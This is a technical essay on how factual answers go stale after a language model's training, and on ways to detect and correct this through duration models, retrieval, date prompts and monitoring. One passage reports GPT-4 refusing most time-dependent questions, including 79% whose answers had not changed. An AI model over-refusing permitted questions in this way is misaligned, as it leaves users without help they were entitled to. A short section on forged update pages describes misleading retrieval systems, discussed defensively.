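Ignoring the start date therefore doesn't affect confidence if an answer is equally likely to change at any age. With fixed terms of office, the formula gives too much confidence to older answers because they are closer to the end of the term. Confidence in older answers is too low if they are less likely to change than new ones.

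Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, reports that the last pattern is common. He studied when a new value replaces an old one in 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records, and fitted a Weibull distribution to the lifetimes in each cluster of similar facts:

P(duration > t) = e^(−(t/τ)^κ)

Here τ sets the time scale, and κ determines how the risk of change depends on a fact's age. A κ below 1 means that the risk falls as the fact gets older. For example, if τ is four years and κ is 0.5, a new fact has a 42% chance of lasting three years, but one that has already lasted nine years has a 79% chance of lasting three more. Karhade found a κ below 1 in every Wikipedia cluster and in nine of the ten patient clusters. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, whose risk of replacement rises with time.

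A mixture of fast-changing and slow-changing facts produces this pattern even if each fact's risk of changing is constant, so the pattern doesn't show that individual facts become more stable. The patient records also reflect the rules of the simulator that produced them. The explanation matters little for predicting when answers will expire, as long as the pattern holds for those answers.

Karhade also tested retrieval that gives every fact the same decay curve, and found it 18 times worse than ignoring time. Facts in a database have different dates, so a single curve can rank a permanent old fact below a recent one that has already expired. Zhang and Choi's equal reduction, which helped, avoided this problem because their answers all had the same time gap and so stayed in the same order. *HALO* (2025) filters outdated facts by predicting a half-life, the time in which a fact's validity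 falls to half its initial value, but it still assumes that all frequently updated facts share one half-life.

Predictions can be wrong even when the start date and the right distribution are known. About 30% of facts with a 70% chance of still being true will be out of date, and if a fact expected to last ten years changes after one, confidence in the old answer will still be high. Rates of change can also shift, as when faster construction shortens the time a building remains the world's tallest. Other errors come from missing knowledge about the subject. Zhang and Choi's model predicted that the number of episodes of the television series *Touching Evil* would stay the same for one year, although the series had ended and the number could no longer change.

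### Looking up only the answers at risk

A system can use a duration estimate to decide when to consult a newer source, instead of using it to lower confidence. Zhang and Choi had T5 answer each question from its parameters and then estimated how long that answer would last. If the answer was at least 50% likely to have expired, they replaced it with DPR's answer from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia.

| Method | Exact match (%) | Questions needing retrieval (%) |
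|---|---|---|
| T5 only | 17.4 | 0 |
| DPR with 2021 documents | 19.6 | 100 |
| T5, with DPR when the answer has probably expired | 20.5 | 45.7 |

The combination gave 66 correct answers out of 322, compared with 63 when DPR answered everything. A difference of three is too small to show that the combination is more accurate, but it matched DPR with less than half the retrieval. Sending the same share of questions to DPR at random would give about 59 correct answers on average, so choosing them by estimated duration seems to have helped.

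A system that is too cautious loses these savings. Zhang and Choi told GPT-4 that its knowledge ended in September 2021 and that the date was May 2023, then asked it the same questions. It declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, but also 79% of those whose answers had not. Zhang and Choi conclude that it abstained too often. Some of that caution was reasonable, because all the questions depend on time and some answers may have changed between 2021 and 2023. But because GPT-4 declined most questions in both groups, its refusals give a user little help in deciding which answers to check.

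By 2025, GPT-4o seemed to decide when to search partly by whether the answer could change. Pletenev and colleagues gave it 400 questions through its web interface, half with stable answers and half with changing ones, and recorded when it searched. Its searches correlated at 0.66 and 0.77 with two measures of whether the answer could change, one from human labels and one from a classifier. They correlated at no more than 0.36 with measures of uncertainty. The test shows which questions triggered a search, but not how GPT-4o decided.

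### Classifying the question

The classifier in that test, EG-E5, makes a simpler prediction than a duration model. It labels a question "evergreen" if its answer never changes and "mutable" if its answer can. Pletenev and colleagues trained it on 3,487 questions translated into seven languages and tested it on another 1,270. Its average weighted F1, which combines missed cases and false positives for both classes, was 0.906. The best of 12 general language models scored 0.875, GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, and a random baseline scored 0.637.

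EG-E5 often misclassifies superlatives. It labeled the most popular social network as a permanent fact and the oldest currency as one that might change. It can also treat a living author's number of books as final. Errors that labeled a stable answer as changeable were twice as common as the reverse. If the label decides when to search, these more common errors are less harmful because they cause an unnecessary lookup, while the reverse lets an outdated answer through.

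Knowing that an answer can change is not enough to tell whether a reply is right. Pletenev and colleagues used EG-E5's probability to predict which of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were correct on six benchmarks. On its own, it was no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52. Adding it to five uncertainty measures improved all five on SQuAD, one of them from 0.56 to 0.70, but none on Natural Questions.

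This is a poor test of whether EG-E5 helps with stale answers, because the benchmarks' gold answers were old. If Llama gave the former Attorney General's name, the answer could count as correct on a 2017 benchmark. The yes-or-no label also doesn't account for the time gap, so a question about the Attorney General gets the same warning a day after training as ten years after.

In principle, the gap could be compared with the recency classes in RecencyQA, which range from an hour to never. Gemma 3 27B, the best model Piryani and colleagues tested, chose the exact class for only 40% of questions without examples and 52% with a few worked examples in the prompt. Accepting a neighbouring class raised the 52% to 79%. A neighbouring class may be good enough after a gap of ten years, but after six months the difference between "a few months" and "a year" determines whether the answer has probably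 expired.

The labels came from Llama 3.3, not from observed changes, so these scores don't measure how often a model would correctly predict an answer's expiry.

Models also had trouble adjusting to circumstances. For some questions, Piryani and colleagues wrote two contexts that called for different classes, such as one during the Olympic Games and one between them. Gemma 3 was right 47% of the time in one context and 45% in the other, but right in both for only 15% of questions. If its success in the two contexts had been independent, it would have been right in both about 21% of the time. The lower figure suggests it often gave similar predictions in both contexts, which can be right in at most one.

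### Can the model's internals reveal a changed fact?

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, claim that a language model's internal activations indicate which of its facts have gone out of date. They collected 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners, and used Wikidata to find which answers had changed between each model's training and April 2026. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the changed facts from the model's activations while it answered. On facts not used to train it, the probe reached an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.95 across six models with up to 9 billion parameters. Existing measures of confidence and truthfulness averaged between 0.49 and 0.57, close to chance.

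This result is consistent with the argument that nothing inside a frozen model can reveal a later change, because the probe's training labels came from the world after the model's training ended. The probe can learn from those labels that a coach is more likely to have been replaced than a company owner, or that some coaches are less secure in their jobs than others. But its score for any one coach would be the same whether or not he had kept his job. The probe can therefore predict changes, but an operator still has to check whether any particular fact has changed.

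Elbadry and colleagues argue that the signal reflects what each model knows rather than the wording of the question. They gave pairs of models identical prompts about facts that had changed after one model's training ended but before the other's did. The earlier model's score was higher in at least 97.5% of comparisons. But each model had its own probe, trained on its own labels, so the same result could occur if each probe had only learned which years or facts counted as changed for its model. Years were a known problem because a question that mentions 2025 is more likely to concern a changed fact. When the researchers limited the data to questions about years after a model's training, the AUROC fell by 0.07 on average.

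The confidence measurements are useful whatever the probe has learned. Models were somewhat less certain when they gave a stale answer than when they gave a correct one, but confidence levels for the two kinds of answer overlapped heavily. A threshold on uncertainty missed 55% of stale answers on average, and 31% of stale answers had higher confidence than the median correct answer.

### Re-checking a fixed panel

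To detect changed answers directly, an operator can keep a fixed panel of questions and answer them again from current sources. The procedure is simple:

1. Draw a random sample of questions from the system's logs and record each correct answer, its source and the date.
2. At regular intervals, look up the current answer to every question without using the system under test.
3. Compare the old and new answers, and have a second person check any difference.

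In a panel, the same questions are answered again each round, so a confirmed difference in an answer is an output shift. SituatedQA, which updated answers from 2018 to 2021, is close to one round of such a panel.

A small panel is enough to show that some answers have changed. If a share p of answers has changed, the chance that n random questions include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 5% and n = 59 this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or just over 95%. Rarer changes need a larger panel:

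| Share of answers changed | Questions needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 14 |

Estimating how many answers have changed takes more questions than finding one changed answer. If 3 of 59 answers have changed, the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%. Estimating a share near 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460 questions. If none of the 59 answers have changed, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 5%, but not that it is zero.

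The 5% also refers to all the changes since the gold answers were recorded. If 5% of answers change over a year at a steady rate, a panel of 59 has only a 22% chance of including at least one that changed in a given month. Checking more often reduces the delay before a change is found, but it doesn't detect changes outside the panel.

Predictions can reduce the number of questions the panel needs. Suppose that 5% of all answers have changed and that all of them belong to the 16.5% of questions that are time-dependent. Then about 30% of the answers in that group have changed, and checking nine random questions from it gives a 95% chance of finding at least one changed answer. No classifier will identify the group perfectly, so the operator should also check some questions that the classifier labels as stable.

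If a panel contains a larger share of risky questions than users ask, its results must be weighted to give a fair overall estimate. Suppose 20% of users' questions are risky, and the panel contains 80 risky and 20 stable questions. If the answers to 24 risky questions (30%) and one stable question (5%) have changed, the unweighted rate is 25%. Weighting each group by its share of users' questions gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

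The main practical danger is false changes, like the mismatches that ambiguous questions and variant answers caused in SituatedQA. If comparison wrongly reports a change for 5% of unchanged answers, a panel of 59 will produce about three false reports when nothing has changed. The second check should therefore establish when the new answer became correct, which also reveals cases where the original gold answer was wrong. The source must also be current, or the comparison will be between two outdated answers.

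### Monitoring errors as labels arrive

An operator who regularly checks replies against current answers can also watch the system's error rate. Each reply gets a label of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and a sequential monitor raises an alarm when errors become too frequent. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total that grows with errors and shrinks with correct replies. For a system that is normally wrong 20% of the time, one could use

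new total = max(0, old total + label − 0.25)

Each error adds 0.75 to the total, and each correct reply subtracts 0.25. At the normal error rate, the total falls by 0.05 per reply on average, so it stays near zero. If errors rise to 40%, it rises by 0.15 per reply on average and reaches an alarm threshold of 6 after about 40 checked replies. A lower threshold would give an earlier alarm but also more false alarms.

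*Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (Xu and Klabjan, 2020) describes several alternatives. The Page-Hinkley test is a variant of CUSUM. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent errors more weight than old ones. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) splits a window of recent results at different points and compares the error rates on either side. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) compares the current error rate with the lowest so far and has a lower threshold for warnings than for alarms.

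All of these can detect changed answers only if the labels use current gold answers, because a stale reply still matches the old ones. With current labels, the error rate will rise when answers change, but it will also rise if users start asking harder questions. Running the monitor on a fixed panel of questions removes the effect of harder questions.

Late labels delay detection. Suppose a system answers 500 questions a day, the operator checks 20 of the replies, and each check takes 14 days. The error rate then jumps from 20% to 40%. With immediate labels, the 40 replies needed for the CUSUM test would be available in two days, during which the system would give about 200 more wrong answers than usual. With late labels, the alarm comes after 16 days and about 1,600 extra wrong answers. Checking more replies per day could shorten the two days of collection but not the 14-day wait for labels.

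Xu and Klabjan measured this delay on streams of images of handwritten digits. They introduced nine sudden changes by adding digits from a second collection, and delayed the labels by a random time averaging 2, 4 or 10 batches of 64 images. They also tested their own ensemble, which combines six signals. The table gives the average number of batches before each monitor detected a change.

| Monitor | Average lag of 2 batches | Lag of 4 | Lag of 10 |
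|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 22.0 | 25.1 | 32.0 |
| EWMA | 19.1 | 28.5 | 39.5 |
| Six-signal ensemble | 24.0 | 26.3 | 28.6 |

For EWMA, an extra lag of eight batches added about 20 batches to the average detection time. These averages exclude changes that a monitor never detected. ADWIN and EWMA each missed at least a third of the nine changes. The ensemble missed one or two and slowed down much less as the lag grew.

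The ensemble's advantage probably wouldn't carry over to changed answers. The added images showed the same ten digits in a different style, so the change was an input shift. Four of the six signals need no labels, so they could react to the new images at once. If only the answers changed, those four wouldn't react, and the ensemble could detect the change only after the labels arrived.

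## Do dates and fresh documents remove the output shift?

Dates and fresh documents remove part of the output shift. A date in the question can lead a model to give a newer answer it has already learned, and a current document can supply a newer answer the model hasn't learned. Both methods work much better in some systems than in others, and adding a date can lower accuracy on questions whose answers never changed.

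### Did the answer change, or was the question incomplete?

An output shift arguably leaves the relation between question and answer unchanged, because the original question was incomplete without a date. If the date t is included in the input, the distribution P(a|q,t) stays fixed and only t changes.

This view has a precedent in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996), which traced concept drift to circumstances that a learner cannot observe. In one example, a program learned to move work from overloaded computers to idle ones. It measured only the length of each queue, but whether a given length meant that a computer was overloaded depended on the mix of jobs. The right answer for the same queue length therefore changed whenever the mix did. If the program had also measured the mix, a single rule might have worked throughout.

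For factual questions, the date plays the part of the job mix. A model trained on undated text from several years learns a blend of the answers:

P_train(a|q) = Σ P_train(t|q) P(a|q,t)

The sum runs over dates, and P_train(t|q) is the share of the training text about q that dates from t. Suppose a company replaced its chief executive a year before training ended, and 80% of the training text about the post predates the change. A model that reproduces this blend gives the former chief executive a probability of 0.8 and the current one 0.2. It answers with the former one even though the training text covers both. If the text and the question carried dates, the same model could answer correctly for both periods.

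Widmer and Kubat's remedies are hard to apply to question answering because their programs received the correct answer after every prediction, and the operator of a question-answering system seldom has those answers. The programs used a sharp fall in accuracy to detect a change of context, then discarded older examples. One version also brought back stored rules when an earlier context returned. Stored rules are less useful when the change is tied to the date, because July 2026 won't return the way an earlier mix of jobs can.

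### Dates after training

The missing-date view helps least with dates after t_M, the last date in the training data. These dates matter most to users because that is when they ask their questions. Adding the date to the input turns the output shift into an input shift, but every new input then lies outside the range of the old ones. Chen and Xia's analysis implies that the old data do not determine P(a|q,t) for these new inputs.

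For example, adding "as of August 2026" to the World Cup question does not give a model trained in June the result of the final in July.

Changes settled in advance are an exception. Vietnam's National Assembly voted on 12 June 2025 to cut the number of provinces, and the new structure began operating on 1 July. A model whose training data ended between those dates could have learned the new number and could use it if a question mentioned July.

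| When the answer changed | Can a date in the question help? | Can a current document help? |
|---|---|---|
| Before training ended, and the model learned the new answer | Yes | Yes |
| Before training ended, but the model did not learn it | No | Yes |
| After training ended, but announced earlier | Yes, if the model learned of the announcement | Yes |
| After training ended, without notice | No, except by lowering confidence | Yes |

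### Adding "as of" to the question

In SituatedQA, Zhang and Choi tried the simplest version of the remedy, adding a phrase such as "as of 2017" to each question. They tested DPR with a February 2021 copy of Wikipedia, and BART, a closed-book model whose training text ended in February 2019. Some questions had answers that never change. For the others, the stated date was either the day an answer became correct or a random date while it was still correct. The table gives exact match in percent.

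| System and question | Answer never changes | Date the answer began | Random date while it held | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, no date | 44.2 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 19.4 |
| DPR, date added | 28.8 | 18.5 | 15.9 | 18.6 |
| DPR, date added, fine-tuned on dated questions | 39.8 | 24.9 | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| BART, no date | 27.2 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| BART, date added | 19.5 | 15.7 | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| BART, date added, fine-tuned on dated questions | 26.0 | 18.3 | 16.2 | 18.3 |

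The slight fall in DPR's total accuracy combines two opposite effects. Adding the date raised accuracy on time-dependent questions from 15.3% to 16.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 20.2%. Accuracy fell by 15 points on questions whose answers never change, where a date should make no difference. BART did not improve overall on time-dependent questions until it was fine-tuned. Zhang and Choi scored 57% when they answered a sample of 100 questions themselves, so ambiguous wording and variant answers explain only part of the low scores.

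Both systems did better with the date an answer became true than with a later date. Articles often state when a person took office but rarely list every year the person held it, so later dates probably match less text. When Zhang and Choi added dates, the share of DPR's replies that matched the right answer for some other date fell only from about 9% to about 8%.

Adding the name of a place worked far better, raising DPR's accuracy on location-dependent questions from 6.1% to 25.0%. The comparison is biased in favor of places, though, because Zhang and Choi made these questions by deleting the location from ordinary search queries. Putting a location back therefore produced wording close to what DPR had been trained on.

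### Training on dated text

A developer can attach dates during training as well as when users ask questions. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained T5 to model P(y|x,t), where x is a sentence with a gap, y is the missing text and t is the year. They put the year at the start of the input, as in "year: 2014". The training text was a million news articles for each year from 2010 to 2018.

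TempLAMA, built to test the models, is a set of 50,310 incomplete statements from Wikidata. One is "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", and the correct completion is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. The table gives F1 scores for models with about 740 million parameters each.

| Training method | Statements about 2010–2018 | Statements about 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no years | 28.1 | 19.8 |
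| A separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model, year at the start of each input | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The model trained without years often gave whichever answer was more prominent over the whole period, as the blending formula predicts. When asked who chaired the US Federal Reserve in 2019, it answered Janet Yellen, while the model trained with years correctly answered Jerome Powell.

Dhingra and colleagues found that none of the models could give the new answer to a fact that changed after 2018. The model trained with years did better on 2019–2020 only because it was better at repeating old answers that were still correct.

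However, the model's confidence fell appropriately as the year in the prompt moved past 2018, dropping faster for facts that had changed before than for facts that had not. On 86 statements written to test this, it was more uncertain about where a future basketball All-Star Game would take place than about where the Space Needle would be. Beyond 2022, its uncertainty about permanent facts also began to rise, even though those facts were no more likely to change in later years. This is what one would expect if a distant date is itself an unfamiliar input.

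Training with dates also reduced the number of steps needed to update the model. After 10,000 further training steps on a mixture of old articles and articles from 2019, the dated model matched one retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps. The undated model learned the new year but got worse on the earlier ones.

The later *TiMoE* (2025) combines several expert models and switches off those from periods after the stated date. Its best versions scored about 3% above general models of similar size that had the date in their prompts, and gave fewer outdated answers. This suggests that handling time explicitly helps slightly more than a dated prompt alone.

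### When a model has learned both answers

Adding a date to the question is most likely to help when the training data contains both the old and the new answer. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* and called it "parametric temporal conflict". A model has this conflict if it gives the older answer a higher probability when the question has no date, but gives the newer answer a much higher probability when the question includes one.

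They took 8,746 handovers from Wikidata in which a position, such as head of government, chief executive or sports coach, passed from one person to another. For each handover, they compared the probabilities that four language models gave to the old and new names. To exclude facts that a model had never learned, they kept a handover only if the newer name was reasonably probable in reply to a dated question. The table shows how often the models had a conflict and how often two changes to the prompt resolved it.

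| Model | Conflicts found | Share of retained handovers | Resolved by a date prefix | Resolved by asking for the current fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 101 | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 248 | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 481 | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 596 | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

A specific date worked much better than an instruction to give the most up-to-date fact. This may be because a year appears next to the right name in the training text, whereas old articles also describe their facts as current.

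The recovery rates of 61% to 81% measure how often the newer name appeared when the question used "In" followed by the date. Hossain and colleagues had selected these conflicts because a question beginning with "As of" and a date had already produced the newer name. The rates therefore show that the effect mostly survives a change of wording, but they don't measure how often a date corrects an outdated answer.

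Each model scored the older name higher in about 54% of the 8,746 handovers, or roughly 4,700 cases. Only 2% to 13% of those cases, depending on the model, met this definition of a conflict. A model that knew neither name should prefer the older one about half the time, so many of the other cases may reflect ignorance of minor officials.

The test of whether a model had learned the newer name was also lenient. It required an average log-probability of at least −3 per token, or about 5% for each piece of a word. A four-token name could therefore pass with a total probability of e^(−12), about six in a million. When the models wrote freely instead of comparing two given names, no change to the prompt consistently produced the newer name. The models had not been trained to follow instructions and often continued with definitions, so this is weak evidence about chat assistants.

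Hossain and colleagues provide better evidence that the date itself causes the change in preference. They recorded a model's internal state as it processed the dated question, then inserted that state into the same model as it processed the undated one. Doing this at a single well-chosen layer reversed the preference in 72% to 85% of conflicts. But a classifier trained to find conflicts from the internal state of an undated question performed close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66, so an operator could not use it to add dates only where they are needed.

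### The position of the date

Deployed assistants often receive today's date in a system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. Phan and Nguyen found that for most models this date did not complete the question, contrary to the missing-date view. They asked about 80 Vietnamese wards whose province a reform had merged into another, and counted replies that gave only the old province. All the models compared here had demonstrated knowledge of the reform.

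With step-by-step reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of replies. Starting the question with "as of" and the date instead lowered this share for all eight models tested both ways, including by 74 percentage points for GPT-6. With reasoning on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province when the question started with "as of" and the date. GPT-6 with reasoning still gave only the old province in at least 70% of replies when the date was in the system prompt.

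Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt tells the model the current date, while a date in the question limits what the user is asking about. They planned this comparison after seeing their main results, and each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between models mean little. The difference for GPT-6 is much too large to dismiss for these reasons.

A tool that returned the current date was no substitute for putting the date in the prompt. Of the six models offered the tool, five never used it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, used it for 29% of questions and still gave the old province in all of them. Operators may also not know that the prompt already contains a date. The standard template for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model, inserts one automatically, and without that date the model's correct answers fell from 55% to 9%.

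As in SituatedQA, adding a date could lower accuracy on questions whose answers had not changed. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to assign wards in unmerged provinces to a neighbouring province, and their accuracy on these wards fell by about 20 points. Phan and Nguyen also cite Sanz-Guerrero and co-authors (2026), who changed only the date in the system prompt and saw scores on questions unrelated to time change by up to 14 points. Anyone who adds dates to every prompt therefore needs to test questions whose answers have stayed the same as well as those whose answers have changed.

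### New documents for an old system

When an answer changes without notice after training, only new information can help. A retrieval-based system seems well suited to using it, because an operator can replace the system's documents without retraining. SituatedQA tests this on 267 questions whose answers stayed the same after 2018 and 209 whose answers changed. The table gives exact match scores, in percent, against the answers as of February 2021.

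| System | Same answer | Changed answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, 2018 documents | 27.3 | 7.2 | 20.1 |
| DPR, 2021 documents | 26.6 | 11.5 | 15.1 |
| DPR, 2021 documents, fine-tuned on newer answers | 28.1 | 17.2 | 10.9 |
| BART, no documents | 28.8 | 5.3 | 23.5 |
| BART, no documents, fine-tuned on newer answers | 28.1 | 6.7 | 21.4 |

New documents closed only a quarter of the gap, raising DPR from about 15 correct answers out of 209 to 24. The changed questions may be harder in other ways, so a perfect update might still leave some gap. But fine-tuning then raised DPR's count to 36 with the same documents, so they must have contained answers that DPR had not been using. The same kind of training added only 1.4 points for BART, which suggests that DPR mainly learned to use new passages better instead of memorising new facts.

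Zhang and Choi's later test, on 322 questions, gave a similar result. New documents raised DPR's exact match from 17.1% to 19.6%, recovering about an eighth of the loss since 2018. Calibration error was 0.370 with the new documents, higher than the 0.235 reached by keeping the old documents and adjusting DPR's confidence for fact duration.

A new document may fail to help because the retriever doesn't find it. Dhingra and colleagues give the example of a question about which countries were affected by the 2020 hurricane season. The relevant passage might mention only damage caused by "Iota", and a retriever trained before 2020 would not have learned to connect that name with a hurricane. The changed answer therefore comes with an input shift in the wording of the documents.

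The reader may also ignore a passage that the retriever did find. Phan and Nguyen cite Longpre and co-authors (2021), who reported that fine-tuned readers relied too much on memorised answers when a passage named someone else. Sobhani and colleagues report that recent models still often followed a confident answer from memory over the official text they were given.

DPR is an old system, and small current models can read a new passage well when given one. Phan and Nguyen tested seven models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, none of which had information about the Vietnamese reform. Given passages written after the reform, the models answered between 71% and 98% of the questions correctly. The test left out retrieval, and most of the passages were easier to read than ordinary articles because they were short texts generated from official tables.

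### Old and new passages together

Most real collections contain some outdated documents. When an answer changes, the old and new articles about it are still similar in subject and wording. A search by meaning therefore tends to find both, and the similarity score does not take into account which is newer.

Phan and Nguyen measured the effect by giving models passages from before and after the reform in mixed order. When both passages came from the same kind of source, the seven small models gave outdated answers to 14% to 30% of questions, compared with 2% to 19% when they saw the new passage alone. Printing each passage's date above it recovered at most 4 percentage points.

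Mixing old and new passages led to more outdated answers when the new passage was a Wikipedia excerpt and the old one a short generated text. On 220 such questions, the small models gave outdated answers 32% to 62% of the time, perhaps because the generated text stated its answer more plainly. Five models with prior knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers only 1% to 16% of the time. These models were also larger or came from other companies, so prior knowledge may not explain the difference. If it does, mixed passages are most harmful just after a change, when no model has yet learned the new answer.

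Phan and Nguyen cite two other studies with similar findings. Ouyang and co-authors (2025) found that outdated documents distract models from current information. Zhou and co-authors (2026) found that agents searching the web sometimes treated an older date from a page as the present, even though their system prompt gave the current time.

Deleting every old document does not work in general, because users also ask about the past. In the customs rules that Sobhani and colleagues studied, an amendment replaces a duty rate from a stated day, but the earlier rate remains the correct answer for goods imported before then. A system therefore has to use the version in force on the date the question concerns. The best of the nine models they tested averaged 68.5% over eight kinds of task. When a question gave its date only indirectly, for example as three years after another date, the best accuracy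 was 59.7%. The models' training data extended past the newest rule, so part of the difficulty was choosing between versions.

### Forged updates

A forged document can imitate a genuine update. If someone plants a page with the same wording as a true report of a minister's resignation, a system that would accept the report will also accept the forgery. To tell them apart, the system needs evidence other than more copies of the same page, such as a statement on the ministry's website or a report from a newspaper that did its own checking.

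Sobhani and colleagues' test comes close to this situation, and even the best model mostly failed it. Each of the 116 questions began with a confident statement of the wrong version of a rule, and in one condition the correct clauses appeared above that statement. The false statements imitated honest mistakes, such as pasting a superseded rule into a prompt, so the test does not show how models would respond to a deliberate forger.

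Reducing one of these failures increases the other, because a model that relies more on its documents will accept more genuine updates but also more stale or forged claims. Suppose that passages contradict a model's memory on 100 questions. If the passage is right on 90 of them and the memory on the other 10, the model does better by always following the passage. If the passage is right on only 30 and the memory on the other 70, it does better by always ignoring the passage. A forger can also choose which question to target, so even a collection that is right 90% of the time offers little protection for a question whose answer someone has a reason to falsify.

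## Can a fall in score be divided between the two shifts?

A fall in score can be divided between the two shifts if the old and new questions overlap and the evaluator has correct answers for both. The evaluator re-weights the old results to match the new mix of questions, counts the resulting change in score as the effect of the input shift, and attributes the rest of the fall to the output shift. Part of the fall usually depends on both shifts together, so the size of each share depends partly on the convention used to divide it.

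### Re-weighting the old results

Suppose a system answers 90% of type A questions correctly and 50% of type B. At first 80% of all questions are type A, so its score is

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82

Then the mix moves to half A and half B, and a fifth of the answers to type A questions change. Whether an answer changes has nothing to do with whether the system had it right, and none of the system's old errors becomes correct. Its accuracy on type A therefore falls to 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72, and the new score is

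0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.61

To divide the fall of 0.21, the evaluator applies the new mix to the old accuracies:

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70

The system would have scored 0.70 if only the mix had changed. The input shift therefore accounts for 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12, and the output shift for the remaining 0.70 − 0.61 = 0.09. In general, if w is a type's share of the questions and s is the system's accuracy on that type,

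input part = Σ (w_old − w_new) × s_old

output part = Σ w_new × (s_old − s_new)

Real questions don't come sorted into types, so an evaluator can sort them by topic, or train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones and use its probabilities to calculate weights. With equal numbers of old and new questions, an old question to which the classifier assigns a 75% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.75/0.25, or 3.

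Dividing the fall in score between the two shifts can help in choosing a remedy. In a market-research example from *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), re-weighting can correct a simulated panel of consumers with too many young urban shoppers, but it can't correct a language model that overstates how much those shoppers would buy.

### Why the order matters

The calculation above changes the mix first and the answers second. An evaluator could equally change the answers first by applying the new accuracies to the old mix. The table shows all four scores.

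| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix (80/20) | 0.82 | 0.676 |
| New mix (50/50) | 0.70 | 0.61 |

If the output shift is counted first, it accounts for 0.144 of the fall, from 0.82 to 0.676, and the input shift accounts for only 0.066, from 0.676 to 0.61. The output shift now looks like the main cause, although the data are the same.

The two results differ because a changed answer lowers the score more when people ask the question more often. Out of 1,000 questions in the old mix, 800 are type A, and the changed answers turn 144 correct replies into wrong ones. In the new mix only 500 are type A, and 90 replies become wrong. The difference, 54 replies or 0.054 of the score, is the joint effect of the two shifts. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) points out that each order assigns the whole joint effect to one factor. In this example the joint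 effect reduces the loss, because type A questions that people no longer ask can't produce stale replies. Each order credits that reduction to the shift it counts second.

Some published procedures first account for the change in the mix of inputs. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which concerns credit risk models, checks whether a change in the borrowers explains a fall in performance, then attributes any remaining fall to degradation of the model. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides the loss in the same order before searching for the subgroups with the largest falls.

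Averaging over the two orders attributes a fall of 0.093 to the input shift and 0.117 to the output shift. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) generalises this average with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's joint result among its players, which here are distributions such as P(q) and P(a|q). For every order, the method switches the distributions from old to new one at a time and records how much each switch changes the score. A distribution's share is the average change from switching it, taken over all orders.

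The averaged shares add up to the total change, and a distribution that hasn't changed gets a share of zero. Swapping the old and new data reverses the signs of the shares but doesn't change their sizes. If the mix is always counted first, the sizes do change, and an evaluator who worked backwards from the new data would get 0.066 and 0.144. These properties are good reasons to adopt the average as a convention, but no experiment could show that 0.117 is the true effect of the output shift.

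The average can also hide the fact that a shift lowers the score in one order and raises it in the other. Suppose half of type A's answers change instead of a fifth, so that accuracy on type A falls to 0.45, below the 0.50 for type B. The input shift lowers the score by 0.12 if we count it first, but raises it by 0.015 if we count the changed answers first, because people now ask fewer questions of type A, which the system now gets wrong more often than type B. The average is a fall of about 0.05.

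Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues found such reversals in hospital data (*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, 2026). For 139 subsets of intensive care patients, they divided the difference in death rates between men and women into a part due to the patients' condition on admission and a part due to everything else, using each sex in turn as the starting point. Switching the starting point changed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained neural network. Most of these reversals could have been noise, but 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were significant at the 5% level. Quintero and colleagues therefore object to averaging the two orders and recommend always reporting both. That seems right for question answering too, since the second calculation takes almost no extra work.

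### Dividing the loss among more causes

The Shapley method can handle more than two distributions, but the analyst has to choose them. Zhang and colleagues show that this choice can't be made from the data alone, because a change in the inputs and a change in the frequency of labels can produce the same loss. Their method therefore also needs a causal graph, drawn up in advance, of how the data are generated. For factual questions, P(q) and P(a|q) are the natural choice, for the reasons given earlier.

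In one test, they trained a model on patients in the Midwestern United States to predict deaths in intensive care, then applied it in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the fall in performance to a difference in patients' ages, which the researchers had partly created by removing older patients from the training data. Training on more older patients then reduced the fall by 36.6%. This is some evidence that the attributions can help in choosing a fix, although the researchers already knew about one of the causes.

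### Questions with no old counterpart

Re-weighting works only for new questions that resemble some of the old ones. If nobody asked about the 2026 World Cup final before it took place, re-weighting the old results cannot estimate how the system would have done on such questions.

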